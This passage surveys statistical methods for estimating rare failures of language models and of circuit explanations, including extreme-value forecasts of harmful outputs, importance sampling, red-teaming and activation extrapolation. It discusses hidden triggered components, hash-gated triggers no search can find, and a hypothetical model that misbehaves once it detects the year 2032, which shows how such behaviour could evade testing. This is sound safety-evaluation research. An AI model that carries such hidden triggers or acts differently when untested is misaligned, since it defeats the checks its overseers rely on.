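This score is below the true percentile only if at least k of the n scores are. Each score falls below the true percentile with probability p, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, and

Pr(reported score ≥ true percentile) = Pr(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1).

The exact formula requires 31,236 samples for the 99.9th percentile with a margin of 0.0005 and confidence of 0.999. The evaluator then reports the 16th-highest score as the bound. About 31 scores should lie above the true percentile, and the bound fails only if 15 or fewer do. Hoeffding's inequality, a common general-purpose bound, would require 13.8 million samples for the same guarantee.

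Because the million crossed pairs are not independent, the paper suggests applying the formula as if there were only 1,000. That gives 93% confidence in a bound on the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005. For the 99.9th percentile, the highest possible bound from 1,000 scores is their maximum, which would reach the true percentile only 63% of the time.

A percentile bound doesn't limit the scores above that percentile, however precise the bound is. A bound on the 99.9th percentile would still be correct if the network had a thousand gated components, each with its own one-in-a-million trigger, because together they would act on at most 0.1% of inputs. To bound the score that one input in a million exceeds, the evaluator needs about 3 million independent inputs, as many as it takes to see one particular component of this kind act once.

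The maximum score in a sample is only a lower bound on the worst case, since more sampling can only raise it. By the rule of three, up to about 3 pairs in a million on the indirect-object task could exceed the 8.83 nats found with matched donors, and the rule doesn't limit by how much. The 3-in-a-million limit also applies only to sentences from the dataset. It doesn't cover other inputs, such as the paper's example of a sentence in which Mary has secret plans to give an atomic bomb.

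### Failures that later studies found behind good averages

Also in 2024, Shi and colleagues applied formal hypothesis tests to six circuits, including the same three. One test counted the inputs on which the circuit outperformed the network, which should be about half if the two are equivalent. The two hand-built circuits passed, and the four found in trained transformers failed. This agrees with the poor scores that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reported. But the test doesn't account for the size of each difference, so an error of 10 nats on one input counts no more than a trivial one.

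*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* investigated the clue about objects in much more depth. The researchers first enlarged the published indirect-object circuit until it reproduced most of the network's mistakes, including 137 that the original circuit missed. Random enlargements of similar structure never reproduced more than 41% of the mistakes, so it mattered which parts were added. The researchers then looked for the computation that the original circuit lacked.

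The researchers found that some of the restored heads carry information about the object to the heads that normally suppress the repeated name. This changes the suppression signal, and the Name Mover Heads then copy the wrong name. Transferring only the altered signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 mistakes. When the researchers replaced the information about the object with that from an otherwise identical sentence about a snack, the right answer returned on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the swap but held the suppression signal fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. A second route, through five heads in the first layer, changes how the network represents the correct name and accounts for 35 of the mistakes on its own.

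These experiments support the suspicion from 2024 that components outside the circuit respond to the object. They don't show that romance is involved, because they did not establish which property of a word produces the effect.

A circuit can score well on average and still fail on a common kind of input. An automated method built a circuit for the language model Gemma-2 2B from multiple-choice science questions, 38% of which the model answered wrong. With 1% of the network's edges, the circuit preserved 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Part of this gap arises because a model's wrong answers often win by a small margin, so a slight disturbance can reverse them. Comparing right and wrong answers with similar margins narrowed several gaps on the science questions, but gaps remained in every indirect-object setting reported.

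*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that the way researchers run the circuit can also hide failures. Its authors extracted 75 circuits from five language models in the Pythia research family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models' task was to continue a random sequence of words that had begun to repeat. The authors varied how common the words were and ran the extraction three times for each condition.

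They then used two methods to score the edges that all conditions shared. Edge-level scoring keeps only the edges that the algorithm selected. Source-level scoring, the more common method, keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was higher at source level by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest. If a circuit contained even one edge from the gated component, source-level scoring would keep the component's entire output. The circuit's output would then match the network's even on a triggering input, so the failure would not appear among the worst cases.

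Circuits with similar accuracy can also fail on different inputs. In the four larger models, one circuit in a pair succeeded and the other failed on 7% to 22% of examples. Circuits from different word-frequency bands agreed slightly more often than circuits from the same band, which the authors take as evidence that the bands don't have separate mechanisms. An input's bad score may be an accident of one extraction, since in the largest model only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs. An input that scores badly for every one of several circuits is better evidence that something is missing. Each test set had only 225 examples, though, so the study provides little evidence about behaviour that occurs on fewer than about one input in 75.

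### Extrapolating from the largest scores

The highest scores in a sample also contain information about scores that the sample didn't reach. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such values. One of its main results is that, under fairly general conditions and after suitable rescaling, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws from the same distribution approaches one of only three types. An estimator can therefore concentrate on the tail. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that such methods use only the small number k of the n observations that are relevant to extrapolation.

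Jones and colleagues use the theory to forecast harmful outputs. For each query they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to that query shows a certain behaviour. A query that has never produced the behaviour still provides information, because its probability might be one in a thousand or one in a billion. They convert each probability q into a score ψ = −ln(−ln q), which increases with q, and assume that the tail of the scores resembles that of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three types. The fraction S(ψ) of queries that score above ψ then follows

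ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

with a negative slope a. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The score that one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so the forecast is

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability q above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. Between these points, −ln q falls from 6.9 to 4.6, so it is multiplied by about 2/3. A straight line in ψ means −ln q is multiplied by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is then 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000, 13% for the worst in 100,000 and 26% for the worst in a million.

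Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, and this method's were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the other method. The average error fell by 0.68 orders of magnitude when the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries.

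Angell and colleagues describe a related forecast of the chance that at least one of n queries has a risk above τ. This chance is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, where F(τ) is the chance that a single query's risk is at most τ. Extreme value theory can be used to estimate F in the tail.

This approach isn't limited to harmful outputs, and one can try a rough version on the circuit scores of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso. With matched donors, the indirect-object circuit's score is 3.85 nats at the 99.9th percentile and 5.34 at the 99.99th, so it increases by 1.49 when pairs are ten times rarer. Adding that increase twice more gives 8.3 nats for one pair in a million, close to the actual maximum of 8.83 in a million pairs. The same calculation gives 9.9 for the docstring circuit, where the maximum was 9.97, and 0.70 for greater-than, where it was 0.60.

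### When the failure has its own mechanism

These forecasts would be the same if the network also had a gated component whose output was zero on every sampled pair, because the scores that determine the line would not change. On a triggering input, the indirect-object circuit would score about 10.6 nats, its usual 0.6 plus the component's 10. The line predicts a score that high for one pair in 33 million, but the component produces it on one input in a million. If the component added 20 nats, the line would predict one in 170 trillion, while the actual rate would still be one in a million.

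Extrapolation works when the worst failures are stronger versions of failures that also occur on common inputs. For example, a model's chance of complying may rise gradually as queries become more persuasive. The gated component's errors are not stronger versions of the circuit's ordinary errors, so they can't be predicted from the size of the ordinary errors.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse where the method of Jones and colleagues goes wrong. The method needs a tail that stays straight out to the scale of deployment and an evaluation set that includes the kinds of input with the highest deployment scores. If the evaluation set is too small to include a rare but dangerous kind of input, the forecast will be too low. Random error in the highest scores tends to push forecasts up, which fits the slight overestimates that Jones and colleagues observed.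 Past overestimates therefore don't show that a forecast will be high enough when the evaluation set is missing a rare kind of input.

Forecasts were also too low on real text. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts with a toxicity label from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and scored each by the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast was below the highest score in the larger set. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050 prompts.

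Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until its tail becomes predictable. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a language model guarding a password and an agent avoiding traps in a grid. Fine-tuning requires a training set large enough to contain the rare kinds of input, and it changes the model instead of explaining it. They also note that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster given only common inputs can succeed. An evaluator who suspects a mechanism like the gated component needs either an input that triggers it or a measurement inside the network, which may show the component coming close to its threshold even when its output is zero.

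## Importance sampling: finding rare inputs and reweighting them

Importance sampling lets an evaluator find inputs that trigger the gated component without waiting for one to turn up in a random sample. It draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare event more common, then reweights the results to estimate the event's probability under the original distribution. A few thousand samples can be enough to estimate a probability of one in a million if the new distribution suits the event. Otherwise the estimate is usually zero, and the evaluator can't tell from the sample alone that it is wrong.

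### Low probability estimation

The Alignment Research Center states the problem for a model M, an input distribution D, and a yes-or-no property C of the output that a computer can check. C equals 1 if the output has the property and 0 otherwise. Low probability estimation is the task of efficiently estimating

Pr over x from D of [ C(M(x)) = 1 ]

even when this probability is too small for the event to appear in an affordable sample.

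Wu and Hilton studied a simple version, in which the event is that a small transformer outputs a particular token, such as "tree". The transformer always outputs the token with the highest logit. All inputs from a given distribution have the same length, and their tokens are drawn independently at random. One distribution consists of random English words, and another of "She screamed:" followed by random capital letters and punctuation.

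A formal property can describe much more complex behaviour than producing a single unwanted token, which the Center concedes would be easy to block with a filter. For example, the Center suggests formalising "the model writes buggy code" by passing the output to a second model, asking whether the code contains bugs, and checking whether the answer ends in "yes". Hilton points out that the model being studied doesn't have to be deterministic, because one can treat its random choices as part of the input.

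### Disagreement between a network and its explanation

Nothing in the definition requires M to be a single network. M can be a program that runs both the network and the circuit on x and returns the KL divergence d(x) between their outputs. The property is then that d(x) exceeds a threshold τ, and the quantity to estimate is

Pr over x from D of [ d(x) > τ ],

the probability that the explanation is wrong by more than the tolerance. With resample ablation the donor is random too, so the input becomes a pair of texts.

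This is only a possible use of the definition. A literature search in December 2026 found no published study that applies importance sampling to an explanation in this way. The closest work is the test by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who looked for the largest disagreements but drew their inputs from the task's ordinary distribution, so their samples needed no reweighting.

The threshold has to be above the explanation's ordinary errors. For the indirect-object circuit with matched donors, a threshold of 9 nats is just above the worst score in a million pairs, so it would exclude nearly all of these errors but detect the gated component. The estimate would still include every disagreement above 9 nats, whatever its cause. To separate the causes, the evaluator would have to examine the inputs the search found.

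### The reweighting identity

Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under a new one. Write 1[x] for a function that equals 1 if x produces the event and 0 otherwise. The probability of the event is

P = Σ p(x) · 1[x] = Σ q(x) · (p(x) / q(x)) · 1[x].

The second sum multiplies and divides each term by q(x), which leaves its value unchanged and makes it an average over inputs drawn from q. The evaluator can therefore estimate P by drawing n inputs from q, adding up the weights p(x)/q(x) of those that produce the event, and dividing by n. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is P, as long as q gives some probability to every triggering input that p can produce.

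Suppose an input consists of two tokens, each uniform over 1,000 words, and the gated component acts only on "red" followed by "kite". This pair has an original probability of one in a million. Let q give "red" a probability of 0.1 in the first position and "kite" a probability of 0.1 in the second, and spread the remaining 0.9 in each position evenly over the other 999 words. The pair then has a probability of 0.01, so 10,000 inputs drawn from q contain about 100 hits. Each hit has a weight of 0.000001/0.01, or 0.0001. With 100 hits, the estimate is 100 · 0.0001/10,000, which is one in a million. The number of hits typically differs from 100 by about 10, so the relative error is about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million inputs for the same accuracy.

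The table shows what happens in 10,000 samples if q favours other words.

| Words with probability 0.1 | Chance that a sample is the trigger | Weight of a hit | Expected hits | Chance of no hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" and "kite" | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 100 | almost 0 |
| "red" and a wrong second word | about 1 in 11,000 | 0.011 | 0.9 | 41% |
| two wrong words | about 1 in 1.2 million | 1.23 | 0.008 | 99.2% |
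| none (the original distribution) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 99.0% |

Getting one word right helps a great deal. With two wrong words, the estimate is zero in more than 99% of attempts. When an attempt does produce a hit, the estimate is 1.23/10,000, over 100 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, but that helps little if someone runs the procedure only once. If every result is zero, the usual standard error computed from the sample is also zero.

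The rule of three still gives an upper limit, but a loose one, because the rule applies to the event's probability under q. If no input has a weight above W, zero hits in n samples limit the original probability to about 3W/n. In the example W is 1.23, so the limit from 10,000 samples is 3.7 in 10,000, slightly looser than with ordinary sampling.

The best possible q is the original distribution restricted to the triggering inputs. Every sample would then produce the event and have a weight of exactly P, so a single sample would be enough to find P. Building this distribution requires knowing all the triggers in advance, so practical methods use a signal that is easier to obtain to guess which inputs are likely to produce the event. Both methods that Wu and Hilton tested use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the model's output.

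### Changing each token's probability separately

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the tokens independent but makes some of them more likely. To define a gradient for text, it represents each position as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the token present and 0 for all others. The gradient of the target logit M_t with respect to the entry for token v at position i approximates how much that logit would rise if v were at that position.

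1. Draw inputs from the current q, which can start out equal to p, and compute the gradient for each.
2. Average the gradients to get a score for every token at every position:

 s_i(v) = E over x from q of [ gradient of M_t(x) at position i, token v ].

3. Set the new probability of each token in proportion to its old probability times an exponential of its score:

 q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v) · exp( s_i(v) / T ).

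4. Since the scores depend on q and q depends on the scores, repeat these steps until q settles.
5. Draw inputs from the final q, run the model, and weight each hit by the product of p_i(x_i)/q_i(x_i) over all positions.

The distribution q maximises the average score minus T times the KL divergence of q from p, so a high temperature T keeps q close to p and a low one concentrates it on the highest-scoring tokens. In the example with 1,000 equally likely words, "red" reaches a probability of 0.1 if its score is 4.7 · T higher than that of the other words.

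For the disagreement event, a measure of disagreement has to replace the target logit as the guide. KL divergence is a poor choice where the explanation is nearly exact, because it is then near its minimum and its gradient is near zero. The difference between the network's logit gap and the circuit's would be a better guide. The guide doesn't have to match the event, since the reweighting is valid for any q that gives every trigger nonzero probability.

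The tokens in sentences from the indirect-object task aren't independent, because one name appears twice. An evaluator could instead treat the slots of a template (the two names, the place and the object) as the independent units. For ordinary text, the Center suggests using a separate language model as the input distribution, which would require changing the method.

### Conditions that need two tokens together

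ITGIS scores each token by its average effect, so it can miss tokens that matter only in combination. Suppose a network multiplies a signal for "red" by a signal for "kite", so that the target logit rises by 20 when both words are present and is unchanged otherwise. The gradient for "red" is 20 when the second word is "kite" and 0 for the other 999 words, so the average is only 0.02. Giving "red" a probability of 0.1 based on that score would require a temperature of about 0.004. At that temperature, an irrelevant word with an average score of 0.05 would get about 99% of the probability in its position.

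The Center gives the example of a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. If all 1,000 words are equally likely, each has the same average effect, so the scores contain no information. Better scores would not solve the problem, because a distribution with independent tokens can make matches common only by concentrating on a few words, such as "red" in both positions. It will then almost never produce the hundreds of other matching pairs.

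### A random walk towards a high logit

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, or MHIS, drops the independence and scores the whole input:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp( M_t(x) / T ).

In the matching-tokens example, q makes every matching pair more likely by the same factor. If matching raises the logit by 6.9 · T, matching pairs have half of q's probability, spread evenly over all 1,000 words.

We can't sample from this distribution directly, because normalizing the right-hand side requires summing it over every possible input. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm avoids the sum by taking a random walk through the inputs.

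1. Start from a random input x.
2. Pick a position at random and compute the gradient of the target logit there. Draw a replacement token, favouring tokens that the gradient suggests would raise the logit. This gives a proposed input x′.
3. Run the model on x′ and move there with probability

 min( 1, [ q(x′) · φ(x | x′) ] / [ q(x) · φ(x′ | x) ] ),

 where φ(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x. Otherwise stay at x.
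4. Repeat many times. In the long run, the walk visits each input in proportion to q.

The unknown total cancels in step 3 because it divides both q(x′) and q(x). The φ terms correct for bias in the proposals. Wu and Hilton adapted their proposal method from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which finds prompts that make a model ignore its safety training.

The total does matter for the final weights. It equals Z, the average of exp(M_t(x)/T) over the original distribution, and the probability of the event is

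P = Z · E over x from q of [ exp( −M_t(x) / T ) · 1[x] ].

An evaluator can estimate Z from ordinary samples if the temperature is high. At a low temperature, a few inputs with very high logits dominate Z, so estimating it becomes a rare-event problem too.

In the network that multiplies its signals for "red" and "kite", the walk proposes one of the two words in its correct position about once in 1,000 steps. Once "red" is in place, the gradient for "kite" in the second position is 20, so the walk is likely to complete the pair soon. It might find the trigger in a few thousand steps, while random sampling would take about a million. The Center believes interactions between tokens explain why MHIS did better than ITGIS on the larger models in its tests.

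Each proposal requires running the model and computing a gradient. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues added a quick gradient-based check that discards bad proposals before the full model runs, which cut the running time by 16.4% on a one-layer transformer. But on GPT-2, the estimates from both the old and new versions were far from the true values and tended to be too low. The researchers suspect that the walk rarely reached the inputs that produce the event.

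### Gates without a gradient

Both methods depend on the gradient giving some hint of the trigger before the search has found it. The gated component may give none. Suppose it computes

h = (1 if the first word is "red") + (1 if the second word is "kite") − 1.5

and multiplies the vector it writes by h if h is positive, or by 0 if not. With both words present, h is 0.5 and the component acts. With one word h is −0.5, and with neither it is −1.5. In both cases the output is zero, and it stays zero under any small change to the input, so the component contributes nothing to the gradient.

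ITGIS therefore doesn't favour "red" or "kite" unless one of its samples already contains both. MHIS doesn't favour them either, and if it happens to propose "red", nothing makes it more likely to keep the word. Its walk would need on the order of a million steps to reach the trigger, and each step takes more compute than an ordinary sample. GPT-2's feed-forward units use a smoother function than this, so their gradient far below the threshold would be tiny instead of exactly zero, but other influences on the logit would be much larger.

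An evaluator who looks inside the component can do much better by guiding ITGIS with h instead of the logit, because h rises by 1 for each correct word, whatever the other word is. With a temperature of 0.21, ITGIS then gives "red" and "kite" probabilities of about 0.1 each, which is the successful distribution from the first row of the table. But the evaluator would have to suspect this particular component or repeat the search for every unit outside the circuit. This example is also favorable because h is a simple sum. Many other functions could decide when a component acts, and some don't show partial progress.

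Methods without gradients have the same weakness when they rely on partial progress in the output. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often random prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers. Their method generates prompts by mapping random numbers to tokens and keeps the fraction whose answers are most severe. It then makes small random changes to those prompts, rejecting any change that takes the severity below the lowest value kept, and repeats the selection. The estimated probability of an answer extreme enough to count is the product of the fractions kept at each level and the fraction of the last set that qualifies. If each level keeps one prompt in ten, five levels followed by a last set in which a tenth of prompts qualify give an estimate of one in a million.

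The method worked with as few as 200 evaluations. It needs only the model's answers, so the researchers could apply it to the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The probabilities apply only to the artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use. Climbing through levels makes sense for length, because a prompt that causes a long answer may be close to one that causes an even longer answer. But a search for disagreement would climb towards the circuit's worst ordinary errors, which may not be near the gated component's trigger.

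### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Much of the recent work on rare events in language models keeps the prompt fixed and asks how often a random answer to it has some property. For a prompt c, the quantity of interest is

Pr over answers y from the model, given c, of [ y has the property ].

If c doesn't trigger the gated component, sampling more answers to c won't make it act unless the trigger can occur in the model's own answer. This exception exists because each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next.

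Angell and colleagues apply the reweighting identity to answers. Their q is an unsafe version of the model, which they make by activation steering. They take the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add a multiple of it to the residual stream as the model generates text. A very unsafe model often produces harmful answers, but the original model might never have written them. To keep q close to the original, they blend the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose one combination of settings on a tenth of the prompts and use it for all of them.

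The method weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under q. With 1,000 answers per prompt, its estimates for harmful requests generally agreed with those from 10,000 answers drawn by ordinary sampling. It also matched or beat ordinary sampling in tests of flattery and fabricated facts, with the greatest advantage where these behaviors were rare. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

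A further experiment by Angell and colleagues shows how much can depend on a prompt's wording. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The paraphrases generally kept the meaning and were not designed to get around a model's safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. The low figure is uncertain, since 10,000 ordinary answers are too few to confirm a probability that small. The method didn't search for worse paraphrases, but the researchers suggest that their estimates could guide such a search, or be combined with a method like Wu and Hilton's to cover a whole distribution of prompts.

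Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in the post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe version of a model, but extrapolate instead of reweighting. They blend the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed. They measure how often the blended model complies with a harmful request as they vary the original model's share of the blend. Below a compliance rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as that share increases. For example, if the rate is 10% when the original's share is 50%, and 1% when its share is 60%, extending the line gives an estimate of one in a million for the original model.

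They tested the method on requests, drawn from a standard set of 200, that the model never complied with in 100 attempts. The method had to distinguish requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with. It ranked the requests as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. It also beat importance sampling, but that comparison drew answers straight from the altered copy, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to reduce error. The test measures ranking, so it provides less evidence about the accuracy of the probabilities. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical regularity that may fail elsewhere.

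Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the unsafe copy. They use the original model to generate many answers in parallel, pause at intervals, and group the partial answers by signals in the model's activations that may predict the event. They copy partial answers in sparse groups, drop some in crowded groups, and adjust the weights so that each group's total stays the same. For example, if one of 100 equally weighted partial answers is alone in a promising group, the method might replace it with 50 copies, dividing its weight of 0.01 into 0.0002 each, and continue them independently. If 5 of these copies end in the event and no other answer does, the estimate is 0.001. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but a bad grouping makes the method inefficient. According to Angell and colleagues, the experiments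 in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead search for rare answers with a random walk over outputs, to study the readability of stories from a small model.

One could apply this setting to explanations by fixing a sentence and choosing the donor at random. This would give the probability that a random donor makes the circuit fail on that sentence. It would reveal the gated component only through donors that trigger it, and finding those again requires searching over inputs.

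### Red-teaming and adversarial training

Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make a model fail. Importance sampling also searches for such inputs, but it records how likely each one was under the original distribution p and the search distribution q. Eshra and colleagues note that automated red-teaming shows where and how a model fails but not how probable failure is, because it moves towards prompts that cause failures. Human red-teaming has the same problem, because the weight p(x)/q(x) is unknown when nobody can say how likely the team was to write a given prompt.

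The Alignment Research Center proposes another way to connect the two, which is to treat the red team as a random process that produces inputs and ask how likely it is to produce a failure. The red team's inputs then define the original distribution D instead of being a means of searching it. A red team that has found no failures may still have a small chance of finding one on every attempt, and a low probability estimator should measure this chance.

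Developers can also use an estimate as a training target, adjusting the weights to make it smaller. With importance sampling, the estimate consists entirely of failures that the search found, so reducing it is essentially adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model until they no longer do. A trigger that the search missed contributes nothing to the estimate, so the training does not target it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) proposes training against estimates that don't come from samples, which could reduce the probability of a dangerous event that never occurred during training.

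A similar loop could improve explanations. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest using their adversarial scores in automatic circuit discovery, which they expect to produce more robust circuits. Disagreements found by importance sampling could be used the same way, though this would again miss any trigger the search never reached.

### Triggers that no search can find

In Hilton's example of a model that misbehaves once it detects that the year is 2032, a tester might change the dates on old newspaper articles, but a capable model could notice other details that don't fit. The tester doesn't know who will be president in 2032, for instance, but can randomise the name and every other uncertain detail, in the hope that a few of the resulting texts are convincing. Hilton suggested this when an audience member at Hilton's talk asked how anyone would find a distribution that contains the trigger.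 It makes the tester's job easier because the distribution only has to include a convincing text somewhere, although importance sampling still has to draw one.

For some conditions, drawing a triggering input is practically impossible even though the distribution contains many. For example, a mechanism might act only on inputs that SHA-256 turns into a particular string. SHA-256 is a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any input into a string of 256 bits that looks random. Computing the string is quick, but nobody knows a much better way to find an input with a desired string than trying inputs one after another. A small change to the input changes the whole string unpredictably, so finding an input whose string is close to the desired one doesn't help to find an input that matches it.

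Consider a component that acts only when the hash of the input begins with 20 zero bits. It acts on about one input in 2²⁰ (1,048,576), almost exactly as often as the gated component. No known choice of q makes such inputs more common, so importance sampling has no advantage over ordinary sampling. A few million tries would still find a trigger, but with 80 zeros, a computer that tested a billion inputs a second would need about 38 million years on average. Anyone who recognises the hash function can estimate the probability without finding a triggering input, by treating each bit as a fair coin toss. The estimate is 1/2²⁰ for 20 zeros and 1/2⁸⁰ for 80.

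## Activation extrapolation: estimating the tail without finding an input

Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare event without finding an input that produces it. It runs the network on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the activations or logits, and calculates how often a draw from that distribution would produce the event. Importance sampling returns zero unless its search reaches a triggering input, so Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, considers the task of importance sampling at least as hard as the search in adversarial training. Activation extrapolation avoids this search, but it relies on the fitted distribution being accurate where there are no samples.

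The methods below work at the end of the network, where a single list of activations determines every logit. The event is again a small transformer giving its highest logit to a particular token, such as "tree".

### Fitting a normal distribution to one number

The simplest method is Gaussian Logit Difference, which Wu and Hilton included as a baseline. For each sampled input, it computes how far the target token t is ahead of its strongest rival:

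Δ(x) = M_t(x) − max over i ≠ t of M_i(x).

The network outputs t when Δ is above zero. On ordinary inputs Δ is well below zero, and the method summarises it by its mean μ and standard deviation σ. If Δ followed a normal distribution, the probability of the event would be

Pr[ Δ > 0 ] = Φ( μ / σ ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal number is below z. (Wu and Hilton use a closely related formula with a few fitted constants.) Suppose "tree" is 9.5 behind its strongest rival on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The event is then 4.75 standard deviations away, which corresponds to one in a million. If the normal assumption holds, a thousand samples typically give this probability to within a factor of two.

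The weak point is the assumption of normality. Nearly all the samples come from the middle of the distribution, so they determine μ and σ, and the fit is not tested against the tail. Hilton recalls that when the researchers modelled the logits as normal, the curve fit the body of the distribution but not the tails. Wu likewise found that real activations were far from normal, especially when the inputs came from a small set of possibilities. The normal model turned out to be most useful for letting the researchers split the logits into two parts, and they built their main method on that split.

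### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) keeps the sampled activations instead of replacing them with a curve. It recombines parts of different samples to create activations that no sampled input produced.

1. Run the network on n inputs. For each one, record v, the activations at the last position just before the unembedding.
2. Whiten these vectors, which means rescaling them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Call the result u.
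3. Choose a direction d in the whitened space.
4. Split each u into a part a that lies along d and a remainder b at right angles to it, so that u = a + b.
5. Combine every a with every b, including those from different inputs. This gives n² synthetic vectors.
6. Undo the whitening, apply the unembedding, and report the fraction of synthetic vectors that yield t:

 estimate = (1/n²) · (number of pairs i, j for which a⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ʲ⁾ yields t).

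Suppose there are only two samples, and the model outputs t when the contributions of the two parts, a and b, add up to more than 5. In the first sample, a contributes 3 and b contributes 0. In the second, a contributes 0.5 and b contributes 2.8. Neither sample yields t, but adding a from the first to b from the second gives 5.8. One of the four combinations yields t, so the estimated probability of t is 1/4.

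Whitening requires the mean μ of the vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The method finds a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ and computes

u = A⁻¹(v − μ).

Orthogonal parts of an activation are uncorrelated in the whitened space, whereas they can be correlated in the original space. This makes it more plausible to swap them between inputs in the whitened space.

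Wu and Hilton tried several choices of d and settled on the direction of the shortest whitened vector that makes the network output t. If whitened activations were normally distributed, their density would fall with distance from the origin, so this vector would be the most likely one to produce t. Finding it requires solving a separate optimisation problem. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the public code for this step wrongly rejected valid solutions near the boundary, and that fixing this improved QLD's performance.

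### Counting the pairs without checking each one

A sample of 65,536 inputs gives about 4.3 billion pairs. QLD can count the successful ones without checking each one, because the region of activations that yield t has a simple shape.

Logits are linear functions of the final activations, so the activations that give t a higher logit than a given alternative lie on one side of a flat boundary. The model outputs t when the activation vector is on the correct side of the boundary for every alternative. The region where this holds is convex, so a straight line crosses it in at most one interval. If b stays fixed while a varies, the combined vector moves along a straight line, so the values of a that yield t form a single interval.

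For one particular b, "tree" might beat "house" when a is above 2.1, "dog" when a is above 1.4, and "sky" when a is below 6. The interval then runs from 2.1 to 6. The method sorts all the values of a once, then looks up both ends of the interval in the sorted list for each b. Each lookup is a binary search that takes about 17 steps, so the lookups take about 2 million steps in total. According to Wu, QLD's compute goes mainly to running the network on the original n inputs.

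### How much recombining helps

The gain depends on how much each of the two parts contributes to the event. Wu and Hilton compare three scenarios. In each, a and b can be treated as independent standard normal variables, and the event has probability p.

| Event | Samples needed, in general | For p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No split: a alone exceeds a threshold | 1/p | 1,000,000 |
| Even split: a + b exceeds a threshold | (1/p)^(1/2) | 1,000 |
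| Uneven split: one part counts twice as much as the other | (1/p)^(5/9) | about 2,200 |

With no split, a recombined vector can succeed only if its value of a was already large enough in some sample, so QLD is no better than ordinary sampling.

The other results follow from two approximations. A standard normal number exceeds z with a probability of roughly e^(−z²/2), and the largest of n such numbers is about √(2 ln n). For the uneven split, take the event 2a + b > c. The sum 2a + b has a standard deviation of √5, so p is roughly e^(−c²/10), and c is √(10 ln(1/p)). The best recombined pair joins the largest a to the largest b and reaches 3 · √(2 ln n). Setting this equal to c gives

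ln n = (5/9) · ln(1/p),

which is 2,154 samples for one in a million. The same steps for a + b give an exponent of 1/2. These approximations ignore slowly varying factors. With exact normal tails, the even split needs about 2,600 samples and the uneven one about 5,100, which is still a tiny fraction of a million.

The usual choice of d can make the split uneven. If only one rival ever mattered, the accepted region would have a single flat boundary perpendicular to d, so a alone would decide the outcome and recombining would gain nothing. When several rivals matter, the outcome also depends on b, which affects how large a has to be.

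### Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other

QLD treats a and b as independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Uncorrelated variables are independent if they are jointly normal, but Parulekar and Liu point out that language model activations have heavy tails and a few extreme coordinates, and that this structure can survive whitening.

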